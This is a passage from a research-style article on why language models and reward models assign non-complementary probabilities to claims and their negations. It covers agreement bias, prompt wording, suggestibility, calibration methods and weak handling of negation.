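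$$E = \frac{2.0 + 0.5}{2} = 1.25, \qquad B = \frac{2.0 - 0.5}{2} = 0.75,$$

where $E$ is the pull towards the truth and $B$ is the pull towards "yes". Without the second pull, both margins would be 1.25 and both probabilities 0.78. For a less obvious claim, with an $E$ of 0.5, the same $B$ would make "yes" win both times.

These are probabilities that raters prefer an answer, not that the claim is true. Raters might prefer "yes" because it sounds friendlier. A reward model that learned this preference accurately would still fail the test, and its scores would be a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

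Margins also have no common scale across models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) measured how much a reward model's score changes when a sentence about an occupation uses "she" instead of "he". The average change was about 27 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM, mostly because Eurus-RM-7B's scores are spread much more widely. A $B$ of 0.75 could therefore be large or negligible depending on the model. Dividing $B$ by the typical size of $E$ in the same model removes the units.

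### Every token as the greatest thing ever

Christian and colleagues used an open-ended prompt instead of yes-or-no pairs, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, a benchmark of how well reward models predict human preferences. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a response, about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. The tokens include words in many languages, pieces of words, emoji and scraps of computer code.

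The table describes the scores for tokens that both vocabularies contain. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few scores lie far above the rest.

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2 (27B) | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2 v0.2 (27B) | −9.3 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2 (27B) | −30.4 | 3.46 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 v0.2 (8B) | −18.7 | 2.39 | 1.12 |
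| QRM-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 16.6 | 3.09 | 1.13 |
| URM-Llama-3.1 (8B) | −0.1 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| GRM-Llama-3 (8B) | −14.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | −6.8 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| ArmoRM-Llama-3 (8B) | 0.03 | under 0.04 | 1.06 |
| GRM-Gemma-2 (2B) | −5.3 | 1.40 | 1.46 |

The two Skywork models with 27 billion parameters have the same developer and base model, but their mean scores differ by 21 points, which illustrates how little a score's zero point means.

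All ten score distributions are positively skewed. Almost any token is a bad answer to almost any question, so a reward model that recognises good answers should produce many low scores and a few high ones. The skew doesn't seem to be a bias towards positive words, because it also appeared when Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever.

The highest-scoring tokens differed between models. GRM-Gemma-2 gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while GRM-Llama-3.2, from the same developer, scored "freedom" highest. The lowest scores went to slurs, words for violence, code and, more worryingly, some ordinary names for groups of people. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored "homosexuals" below every token but one. This is a serious fault, but a model can have it even if it treats two opposite questions consistently.

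### Good words and bad words

To compare the prompts, Christian and colleagues used a list of words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For each model and prompt, they fitted one line relating score to rating for the positive words and another for the negative words. A steeper line means a larger difference in score between, for example, "nice" and "superb". They also tested whether more common words score higher, with and without adjusting for how positive each word is.

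| Prompt | Steeper line, on average | Models showing this | Common words score higher | Same, adjusted for positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Greatest" | positive words | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "Best" | positive words | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "Worst" | negative words | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The result for "worst" is weaker than the other two. The average difference was statistically significant, but only half the models showed it. This count matters because a model with widely spread scores can dominate an average of slopes.

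Comparing the "greatest" and "best" prompts tests whether rewording alone changes the scores. The two sets of scores agreed closely in all ten models, so the very different scores under "worst" come from asking for the opposite, not just from changing a word. The adjusted results for common words are less stable, at five models for "greatest" and two for "best".

Christian and colleagues compare the preference for common words to the way people come to like things they see often. Adjusting for how positive the words are removes much of the effect for "best", presumably because positive words are more common in English. For "worst", the adjustment strengthens the effect, since commonness and positivity affect the score in opposite directions. The remaining preference may be partly reasonable, because a rare word is seldom the clearest one-word answer, though GRM-Gemma-2 gave a very high score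 to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own.

### Whether "best" should be the inverse of "worst"

Christian and colleagues infer from the slopes and the words that score well under both prompts that reward models "do not interpret 'best' as simply the inverse of 'worst'". This is true of the scores, but a sensible respondent wouldn't treat the two questions as inverses either.

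Someone grading one-word answers to "What is the best thing ever?" might give "superb" things 4 points, "nice" things 1, and both "annoying" and "horrific" things 0, since neither is any use as an answer. If the scores for "worst" were the exact inverse, they would be 0, 3, 4 and 4, so annoying things would score the same as horrific ones, even though horrific things are clearly worse. A good grader distinguishes among positive words when asked for the best and among negative words when asked for the worst, and the slopes show this pattern.

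The words that score high or low under both prompts are mostly defensible too. Christian and colleagues ranked words by the sum of their "best" and "worst" scores. The prompts' constants don't affect this ranking, because they add the same amount to every word. In all ten models, a noncommittal word such as "subjective", "depends", "disputed" or "impossible" came first or second, and these are fair answers to both questions. In the notation of the margin test, half the sum is $B$ and half the difference is $E$. A large $B$ is a fault for a yes-or-no question and its complement, but here it can measure how well a word works as an answer.

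Not every high sum is so easy to justify. "Belgium" had the fifth-highest sum for GRM-Llama-3. "Love" was near the top for four models, although a high sum doesn't prove that a model gave it a high "worst" score. For GRM-Llama-3.2, "LOVE" was among the top twenty words both by the sum and by the "best" score minus the "worst" score, apparently because its "best" score was high enough to raise both figures.

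A word's score under "best" minus its score under "worst" is the more useful measure. If this difference is larger for "joy" than for "war", the model's preference for "joy" over "war" is stronger under "best" than under "worst", whatever the two constants are. All ten models put words like "joy", "happiness" or "love" at one end of this ranking and words like "war", "cancer" or "abuse" at the other, so every model distinguishes the two questions to some extent. But "joy" could still outscore "war" as the worst thing ever, by a smaller margin. Counting how often the order of two such words reverses would show whether this happens.

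One result suggests that the negative question gets a weaker response. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer strings that GRM-Gemma-2 scores very high or very low. They note that the highest-scoring strings for "worst" scored lower than those for "greatest", at 4.6 against 9.4 for three-token strings. The lowest-scoring strings they found scored about −12.5 under both prompts, so the range of scores also differs: 22.0 points for "greatest", 20.7 for "best" and 17.1 for "worst". A constant difference between prompts would not change the range. The search was not exhaustive and covered only one model.

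### Values that don't reverse

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up study by the same group, used 27 positive and 27 negative prompts to compare how Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models rank words for different kinds of value. Under positive prompts, the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. Both differences reversed under negative prompts, as expected if the models differ in what they value.

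Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity followed a different pattern. The Gemma models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher than the Llama models did, both as answers to "best" and as answers to "worst". The Llama models ranked authority words higher in both cases. The results for loyalty suggest that Gemma-based reward models score loyalty words higher as answers in general. Someone who had used only the positive prompts would have concluded that these models place more value on loyalty. Because the comparison is between two families of models, it doesn't show whether any single model ranks "loyalty" above "betrayal" when asked for the worst thing.

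Asking a reward model for both the best and the worst things is useful because asking only for the best can't separate what it rates as good from what it scores highly as an answer to any question.

### What the raters were asked

Christian and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because developers ask raters which response is better, not which is worse. This may make reward models more sensitive to differences among good responses than among bad ones. That would matter for safety, since a reward model meant to steer a chatbot away from harm has to tell bad responses apart.

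The wording matters only if raters' answers to the two questions imply different preferences. If everyone who calls A better would also call B worse, both questions produce the same data and the same reward model. The human experiments on choosing and rejecting suggest that people are sometimes inconsistent, but the effect has been hard to replicate.

The suggestion also only partly fits the slopes. If the models were always less sensitive to bad things, the line for negative words should be flatter under every prompt. But when the prompt asked for the worst thing, that line was steeper on average than the line for positive words. A weaker version of the suggestion might still explain why nine models showed the expected pattern for "best" and only five for "worst".

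Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list two of the ten reward models, ArmoRM and URM, as trained on ratings of single responses instead of choices between two. Nine of the ten models were more sensitive to positive words under "best", so at least one of these two was. Training on choices between responses therefore can't be the only source of the pattern. This is a weak clue to the cause, because a helpfulness rating also measures how good a response is, and because a sensible grader would produce the pattern anyway.

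Christian and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they compared the models with people. They used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors see two things, such as "bike lane" and "sliced bread", and pick the one they rank higher. The rank correlation between models and people was 0.19 among the 100 things people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. But the website's question is also positive, so the lower correlation could reflect insensitive models, noise at the bottom of the human ranking, or both.

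A more ordinary explanation is that raters rarely compare two bad responses. When they do, asking "Which is better?" still identifies the less harmful one. But if most training pairs contain one acceptable response and one harmful one, the reward model learns little about degrees of harm, whichever question the raters answer.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would show the same pairs of responses to two randomly chosen groups of raters, asking one group for the better response and the other for the worse. They would do this once with ordinary pairs and once with many pairs of harmful responses that differ in severity. Then they would train reward models on each of the four datasets, from the same base model and with several random seeds, and compare how well the models separate mild from serious harm in new pairs. If the raters' question is the cause, the models'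 performance should differ by question. If the choice of pairs is the cause, adding harmful pairs should improve performance under both questions.

### The same test with a different prompt

As with forecasts, rewording alone can account for much of a mismatch, and it can affect reward models strongly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez converted datasets about ethics and stereotypes into pairs of responses and recorded which one each reward model scored higher. In one dataset, the better response is the more pleasant of two situations. Their original prompt was "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", and the response was the situation itself, which doesn't answer the question. In the alternative prompt, they asked for a description of a pleasant situation. They changed the prompt in the same way for a dataset of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions.

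| Reward model | Pleasant, original prompt | Pleasant, new prompt | Acceptable, original prompt | Acceptable, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49.7% | 69.8% | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 58.5% | 73.1% | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 41.7% | 69.3% | 39.4% | 99.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 54.4% | 76.8% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 50.6% | 78.7% | 67.5% | 97.4% |

With the original prompt, INF-ORM-70B preferred the unacceptable action more often than not, so it did worse than random guessing, which would get 50% right. With the new prompt it was almost perfect, although the items and correct answers were the same. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rightly conclude that the low scores reflect the format and not the models' ethics.

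Less drastic changes to the prompt also affected the results. For a dataset of stereotypes, the original prompt was an opening sentence, and the new one added an instruction to continue the text. InternLM2-7B preferred the continuation that contradicts the stereotype in 59% of pairs with the original prompt and 45% with the new one. Across the five models, the preference changed in 13% to 23% of these pairs, depending on the model. The range was 9% to 32% on a dataset that compares pronouns, where the margins are often tiny.

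Some of this is numerical noise. Reward models don't sample their answers, but changing the batch size when scoring identical text changed up to 4.3% of the preferences about stereotypes and 2% to 20% of those about pronouns. These results do show that in a test of opposite wordings, the response has to make sense as an answer to each prompt. They don't come from such a test themselves, because neither prompt reverses the question.

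### Negated questions and negative criteria

There is little direct evidence on how reward models handle negation. The best-and-worst studies use contraries, such as "best" and "worst", and the closest tests of plain negation involve language models that write their own answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models on questions and their negated versions, in separate queries. A correct answer to the original question is wrong for the negated one, but the models changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. A reward model might do better, since recognising a wrong answer can be easier than producing a right one, or worse, if its score depends mainly on the response rather than the question.

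Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the question and left only a worked solution for the reward model to score. This generally changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did. If deleting a question makes little difference, inserting "not" may make even less. But unlike "yes", a worked solution often reveals what the question was. When Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers, replacing "best" with "worst" changed how all ten models ranked their vocabulary.

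The margin test needs only four scores per claim, so it would take little compute to run on open reward models. Using full-sentence responses, such as "The claim is true" and "The claim is false", would show whether a model favours the word "yes" or affirmation in general. It would also avoid the ambiguity of answering a negative question with just "no".

The same problem arises when an LLM judge supplies the reward by checking a response against a list of criteria, some of which describe faults. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes a grading prompt that gives these criteria negative points. The prompt tells the judge to report whether the response meets the criterion, not whether the response is good, so a good response gets "false" on a criterion that describes a fault. *V-Rubrics* (2026) instead rewrites each fault as something to avoid, so that a higher score always means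 a better response. Neither approach tests whether judges grade the two kinds of criteria equally well.

The choice could still affect training. Suppose a judge wrongly answers "yes" 5% of the time when the right answer is "no", and the criterion is worth 10 points. If it reads "gives a dangerous dose" and carries a penalty, harmless responses lose half a point on average. If it reads "avoids giving a dangerous dose" and earns a bonus, dangerous responses gain half a point on average. A judge that leans towards "no" would instead let some dangerous responses escape the penalty under the first wording and deny some harmless ones the bonus under the second. The "avoids" wording is also ambiguous in the same way as the jailbreak questions.

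## Whether unequal answers show inconsistent beliefs

A model may assign a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. Inferring from this that the model has inconsistent beliefs depends on three premises.

1. The two statements are complements.
2. The model has the same information when it answers each question.
3. Each number it reports matches its degree of belief.

If all three premises are true, the model's beliefs violate complementarity, but if any of them is false, the beliefs may still be coherent. The wording of the pair determines whether the first premise is true. The other two are harder to establish.

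The third premise also assumes that a model has degrees of belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) concludes that the evidence for this is inconclusive at best, and that the usual ways of measuring degrees of belief may be unreliable even if models have them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) asks why anyone should expect those beliefs to be coherent. The text that models learn from is full of contradictions, so a model that captured it well would have incoherent beliefs.

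### When a question is evidence

The two prompts in a pair always differ in the statement they contain. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that a model is suggestible, meaning that when it has little information about a topic, a claim's presence in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. For example, a model with no information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to his being born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. These add up to 120%, although the claims can't both be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that this may not be strictly irrational, because each answer reflects a different fact, which is that someone mentioned that particular year.

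A simple calculation supports them. Suppose 50 birth years are equally likely, and people who ask about a year name the right one 60% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random. A model that knows nothing else should give a probability of 60% to whichever year the question mentions. If the questioner is instead working through a list of all 50 years, the mention of a year carries no information, and the model should give that year 2%.

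The same reasoning applies to complements. Suppose a questioner asks about either $P$ or its complement, and picks the true one with probability $t$. Being asked then adds

$$\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

to the log-odds of the statement in the question, whichever one it is. This has the same form as the agreement bias $B$. If the model starts with a probability of 0.6 for $P$ and $t$ is also 0.6, it should answer 0.69 when asked about $P$ and 0.50 when asked about the complement. These are almost the figures in the opening example, and they come from a perfectly coherent reasoner.

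### A questioner who asks both

The defence fails if the model knows that the questioner will ask both questions. Such a questioner asks about $P$ whether or not it is true, so the question is no evidence either way and $B$ should be zero. The same goes for a questioner who tosses a coin to decide which version to ask.

In most consistency tests, though, researchers ask both questions but each prompt contains only one. The model could reasonably answer as if an ordinary user had chosen the wording for a reason, and it would then be mistaken about who is asking. Researchers could test this directly by stating in the prompt that a coin toss decided whether to ask about the claim or its complement. If the model understands this and the excess stays the same, evidence from the choice of question can't explain the excess.

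Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that answers must follow the rules of probability even when they come from separate conversations, as when a person is asked about rain in one and about rain and cold in another. This argument holds as long as the person learns nothing from being asked, but it doesn't answer Wang and Stengel-Eskin, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't have to add up to one when they are based on different evidence.

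This defence is weak for LLM judges. A judge is given the whole comment, so whether the question says "toxic" or "non-toxic" should add almost no information. Suggestibility also doesn't explain why GPT-5 rejected both statements more often than it accepted both. That pattern would be justified only on the assumption that people ask about the false version more often than the true one.

A model's own reasoning can also give it different information for the two verdicts. When a judge reasons before each verdict, it writes a different text each time, and one may mention a consideration that the other misses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, compared answers that branched off from a shared piece of reasoning and found that a model's apparent beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons. The two verdicts may therefore come from runs of the model that reached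 different but individually coherent beliefs.

### Totals over rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested their hypothesis on 1,000 trivia questions. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produce ten candidate answers to each question. They then asked the model about each candidate separately, used the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its confidence, and added up these confidences, giving less weight to candidates that repeat each other.

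A model that recognises its own ignorance should have a total near 1 when it knows the answer and near 0 when it doesn't. A model with a firm misconception should have similar totals in both cases. Qwen3-8B had totals near 0 on some of the questions it got wrong, but others were so large that the mean and median were higher than on the questions it got right. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. For example, when asked for percentages on how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, it gave 100% to eight different numbers of years and 80% to two more.

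The pattern fits suggestibility, but it also fits a habit of saying "yes" when nothing in memory contradicts the claim. Either would have the largest effect where the model knows least. The pull towards 0.5 that Zhu and Griffiths describe explains the pattern less completely. With their formula and the values used earlier, the probabilities of ten rival answers would total 1.8 instead of 1, whether or not the model knew the answer. The pull would have to be stronger for unfamiliar topics to explain why the effect is larger there.

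### Dividing by the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the total to correct the model's confidence. They assume that suggestibility multiplies the confidence in all rival answers to a question by the same factor, and that the underlying degrees of belief add up to one. The factor is then equal to the total, and dividing by it recovers the belief. For an answer $c_0$ with reported confidence $f(c_0)$, the corrected figure is

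$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0)+\sum_{c} f(c)\,u(c)\,k(c)\right)},$$

where the sum runs over the rival answers $c$. The weight $u$ is small for a rival that duplicates others, and $k$ is small for one that doesn't contradict $c_0$. A separate small model estimates both. The two birth years at 60% become 50% each. When Qwen3-8B answered that Carla kept a gun in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, its confidence was 1.00, but it was also sure of a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickled gherkins. The weighted total was 5.91, so its corrected confidence was 0.17.

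The full method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), averages this figure with the share of the model's sampled answers that agree with $c_0$. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

| Model | Questions | Confidence as given | Divided by the total | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
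| Qwen3 (1.7B) | TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the models were overconfident and dividing by a number above 1 lowers their confidence. But dividing by the total also made a right answer more likely to get higher confidence than a wrong one. That probability rose for all six models, from 0.82 to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.64 to 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Dividing every confidence by the same number couldn't have raised it, so the total carries information about whether the model knows the answer.

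The gains don't prove that the answers come from coherent beliefs, since the method assumes that they do. The method would work about as well if a habit of saying "yes" caused the inconsistency. It also doesn't correct totals below 1, because the list of rival answers may not include the right one. That is sensible for trivia, but either a claim or its complement must be true, so a total of 0.8 for the pair is as much an error as a total of 1.2.

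### Faulty reports and faulty beliefs

A model could also have coherent beliefs and report them badly. Stated confidence can change a great deal when the question stays the same. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked for confidence in seven equivalent ways, using different scales and different words for confidence. GPT-4o's stated confidence in one of its answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt raised models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with their token probabilities.

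Matta and colleagues tried to separate a fault in the measurement from a fault in the model. They sampled 16 answers from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions, grouped the answers by meaning, and measured confidence in three ways:

- the probability that the model stated for its answer;
- the token probability of "True" when they asked whether the answer was correct;
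- the share of the 16 samples that gave the same answer.

The probabilities for rival answers should add up to 1, but the totals were off by 5.1 on average for stated probabilities and 4.1 for token-based ones. Both methods gave almost every answer a score near 1, so six rival answers would total about 6. Sample shares always add up to 1 because they are fractions of the same set of samples, so their total gives no information about the model.

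The stated probabilities are also a poor test of belief because the model stated each one right after giving the answer in question, so the conversation was different each time. The token-based method comes closer to asking the same model about a list of rival answers, though each prompt still suggests an answer.

The shares also broke rules that apply to questions with two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Matta and colleagues compared the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone, after supplying the correct answer to the first. The second step should be easier, but the model was less confident on it for 31% of the questions. Under the product rule, confidence in the whole should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second, but the two differed by 0.26 on average.

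However, a coherent model could fail this comparison. Suppose it is 90% sure that the director is Smith and certain that Smith was born in Leeds, so it answers "Leeds" with 90% confidence. If the researcher then says that the director is Jones and asks where Jones was born, the model may have little confidence in any answer. Its confidence falls because the correction removes the basis for its first answer. Supplying the correct first step changes the model's information, which the argument about beliefs rules out. Using only questions whose first step the model already gets right would largely avoid this problem.

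Sampling noise also causes violations. If a model's true share were 0.7 for both the whole question and the second step, and each were sampled 16 times, the whole question would get the higher share about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues describe many of the drops as substantial, so noise probably doesn't explain all the violations, but the 31% figure doesn't measure how often a model's beliefs are incoherent.

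### Where the separation stops

Matta and colleagues recognise that when measured confidences break a rule of probability, the model's beliefs may be incoherent, the method may measure them inaccurately, or both. They therefore also test whether the method gives the same confidence when a question or answer is reworded without changing its meaning. If a method passes these tests and its confidences still break the rules of probability, they attribute the fault to the model's beliefs.

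None of the three methods met that standard. The sampled shares changed by 0.163 on average between paraphrases of a question. The stated and token-based scores often differed greatly between answers with the same meaning. These scores changed little when the question changed, mainly because they were nearly always close to 1. Matta and colleagues nonetheless call the violations found by sampling "model-level failures", a stronger claim than their own reasoning supports.

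Passing both tests wouldn't be enough either. A method that adds 0.42 to the log-odds of every statement gives the same result for all paraphrases, so it passes, but it misreports every belief. Paraphrase tests can miss an agreement bias because they only catch errors that vary with the wording, and the bias can be the same for every wording.

Using sampled shares to measure belief requires a further assumption, that the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's degree of belief in it. These shares depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, which Matta and colleagues used, the model gives the first answer about 69% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it always gives the first answer. The model is the same at all three temperatures, so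 at most one of these figures can be its degree of belief in that answer.

### Beliefs inferred from many answers

Instead of trusting a single report, researchers can ask whether one belief explains many different answers. Smolin and Wilder put 16 kinds of question to models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They represented the model's belief about a case by a single number $z$ and assumed that, for a yes-or-no decision $j$,

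$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)} = a_j + b_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

They then estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered 80% to 95% of the pairs of cases compared. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

Each question has its own offset $a_j$, which can absorb a constant tendency to say "yes". A model could therefore give incompatible answers that all depend on one coherent belief, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that this sometimes happens in weaker models. In the strongest models, stated probabilities were relatively good measures of $z$, so it is safer to assume that their reports match their beliefs. But the formula sets the belief in the complement to $1-z$ by assumption, so a good fit is only indirect evidence of complementarity.

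*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in simulated diagnosis. Suppose a model gives two patients the same probability of a disease but tends to treat the one who has it. Its decision then contains information missing from the stated probability, so that probability can't be the whole belief behind the decision. The paper found that stated probabilities were imperfect summaries of the information in the decisions, but the gaps were small for the strongest models. Some researchers instead look for beliefs in a network's internal activity, which is relevant to the causes of the asymmetry.

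### Contradiction and abstention

If the probabilities of "yes" for a claim and for its negation add up to less than 1, the model may simply have declined to take a side. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes measuring this separately from contradiction. It calls the sum "commitment" and counts only the part above 1 as contradiction. A model that says "no" to everything therefore has no contradictions, but its commitment is low.

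One study tested four small models on 204 logic puzzles, asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises and then whether its negation did. Qwen2.5 (3B) had the fewest contradictions, but it took a clear position on only 7.4% of the puzzles. TinyLlama contradicted itself on every puzzle.

These questions are contraries, meaning that the right answer to both can be "no", because the premises may not settle the matter. For example, "Some students study every night" and "Maria is a student" don't establish whether Maria studies every night, so both answers should be "no". This was the case for 62 of the puzzles, so the correct total for "yes" across the two questions is 0 for those puzzles and 1 for the rest.

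| | Conclusion follows | Negation follows | Neither follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi-2 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

None of the models came close to distinguishing the cases. Mohammad and Hasan describe Qwen2.5 (3B) as abstaining, but the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no". When a conclusion did follow, answering "no" to both the claim and its negation was a logical error rather than an abstention.

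They also report a trade-off between contradiction and commitment, but much of it follows arithmetically because they calculate both from the same total. A total of 1 on the decided puzzles would give full commitment without contradiction.

TinyLlama's totals are weak evidence about its beliefs. They were between 1.54 and 1.88 on every puzzle, whatever the premises were. A habit of answering "yes" explains such regular totals, so we need not assume that the model believes 204 contradictions.

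### What the evidence allows one to say

Contradictory answers to the same question are better evidence about belief, because neither the wording nor the choice of question can explain them. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) used questions chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did, including on AI safety. It is doubtful that the fine-tuned models have settled beliefs on those topics.

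If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation don't add up to one, and noise can't explain the mismatch, then the model took the question itself as evidence about the claim, misreported its belief, or had incoherent beliefs. The two probabilities alone can't show which. If a model reports high confidence in each of ten rival answers, that is better evidence that it doesn't know the answer than that it believes all ten. A large mismatch would be harder to explain as misreporting in the most capable models, because their reports and decisions mostly agree.

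People who bet on the numbers or use them to decide which comments to remove face the same risk whatever the model believes. Even if the model draws a reasonable inference from how a question is worded, that inference doesn't help the person who asked it. A user who chose the wording at random knows that it means nothing, but the model may have treated it as evidence when it answered 0.7. Some of the model's confidence would then come from the user's own wording.

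Asking both questions and keeping only $E$, half the difference in log-odds, removes the effect of that suggestion if it is equally strong in both directions. It also removes any constant tendency to say "yes".

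## Where the asymmetry comes from

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, usually by training it on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and rewarding answers that people prefer (preference training). Pretraining could leave the model poor at handling "not", and later training could bias it toward one answer, "yes" or "no".

When a model ignores negation, its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to more than 1 if the claim seems likely and less than 1 if it seems unlikely. A habit of saying "yes" pushes every total above 1, most of all when the model has little evidence.

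### Weak negation in pretrained models

Early models that learned by filling in blanks largely ignored negation. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Kassner and Schütze gave them pairs such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and the models often filled both blanks with the same word. Ettinger (2020) found a similar failure. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues summarize the two studies as finding that models tend to generate both facts and their negations.

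*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 and similar models on six sets of negation problems. Larger models were as insensitive to negation as smaller ones, or more so, and only instruction tuning helped.

Training after pretraining can teach a model to distinguish a claim from its negation. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, compared the vectors BERT uses to summarize sentences like "there was a red car" and "there was no red car". Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was at least 0.986. After training on question answering, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.38 for the large version of BERT. Large models with this training answered every test question correctly, while small ones mostly answered "no" to everything.

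Asher and Bhar also offer a proof that language models must break complementarity. A language model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the strings it could write next. If any string other than a sentence $\phi$ and its negation $\neg\phi$ has some probability, then

$$\mu(\phi) + \mu(\neg\phi) < 1,$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of writing the string. The proof is correct, but it concerns the probability of writing a sentence, not the probability that a model reports for it. A model might write "It will rain" with probability 0.002 and "It will not rain" with probability 0.001, yet answer "70%" and "30%" when someone asks about each. The argument shows that pretraining doesn't build complementarity in. It doesn't show that a model can't learn it, and the nearly perfect sums in Potash's tests suggest that the newest models have. It also can't explain totals above 1, which are common.

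### Negation that is too weak to change the answer

Current models still fail on some negated questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found that models often answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Larger versions of Gemma 3 did better in this test. The 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 39% of cases when the question was negated, compared with 47% for the 12-billion model and 63% for the 27-billion model. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 60% and GPT-5.6 Luna 48%.

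Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. This is odd if they use the answer to work out what to exclude, but it makes sense if "not" only lowers the original answer's probability. Suppose, for simplicity, that "not" always subtracts 3 from an answer's log-odds. An answer with log-odds of 1 falls to −2, so the model rejects it, but one with log-odds of 4 falls to 1, a probability of 0.73, so the model still accepts it.

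Measurements inside the 12-billion-parameter Gemma support this account. One of its attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) helps retrieve the original answer. The share of this head's attention on words that point to the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled "not" correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

The test may exaggerate the problem for paired questions. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a model that assumes "not" is a typo will answer "Madrid", especially if it is sure of the fact. "Is it false that Madrid is the capital of Spain?" is harder to misread this way. But inattention is probably not the whole explanation. In *This is not a Disimprovement* (2025), Barreto and Jana tried prompts that warn a model about negation or assign it a persona, and these raised overall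 accuracy by at most about 3 points.

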